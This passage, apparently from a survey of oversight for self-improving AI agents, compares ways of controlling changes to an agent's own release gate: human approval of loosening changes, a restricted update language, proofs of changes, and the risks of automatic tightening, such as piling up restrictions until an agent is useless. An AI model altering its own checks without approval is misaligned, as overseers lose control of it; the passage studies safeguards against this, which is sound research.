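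Another approach is to allow changes to the gate only if a person approves them. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, limits how much people have to approve. In the first version of Soni's system, the agent can propose changes only to its policy, such as a threshold or a list of blocked actions. The format for proposals cannot refer to the gate's code. A program works out whether each change makes the policy stricter or looser, without relying on the agent's description. Stricter policies that pass the tests take effect automatically, while looser ones need a person's approval. In one example, the system automatically made its policy stricter by lowering the risk score at which it notifies a person, from 0.80 to 0.59.

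This format is a restricted update language. Moser and colleagues list such languages among the ways to regain guarantees that no automatic gate can give for arbitrary programs, but they leave open which restrictions restore which guarantees.

Tightening rules automatically can cause harm. Many small restrictions can add up until the agent is useless, and when stopping is dangerous, a stricter gate may block the action that would have prevented an accident. The version already running may also break the stricter rule, as in the example of the lower limit.

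A later version of Soni's system can also improve its own abilities, and its gate refuses updates that have passed only outdated tests. This would keep out new programs with the cached-permission error, but it wouldn't remove one that was already running. Soni checked the gate's rules on all 72 possible inputs in a small model and confirmed that the checker rejected deliberately broken gates. Soni acknowledges that the results are self-graded, so they are weak evidence of how the gate would perform against an outside attacker.

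A third policy requires a proof for each change to the gate, as Milawa does for its checkers. This works well for changes that make a gate faster or stricter.

But no such proof can justify a gate that permits something the old one would have refused, such as Ben's access after the service introduced delegation. Whether he should have it is a decision about the service, so proofs are best suited to changes that keep the gate within its existing rules. A person has to approve any change that gives the agent new permissions.
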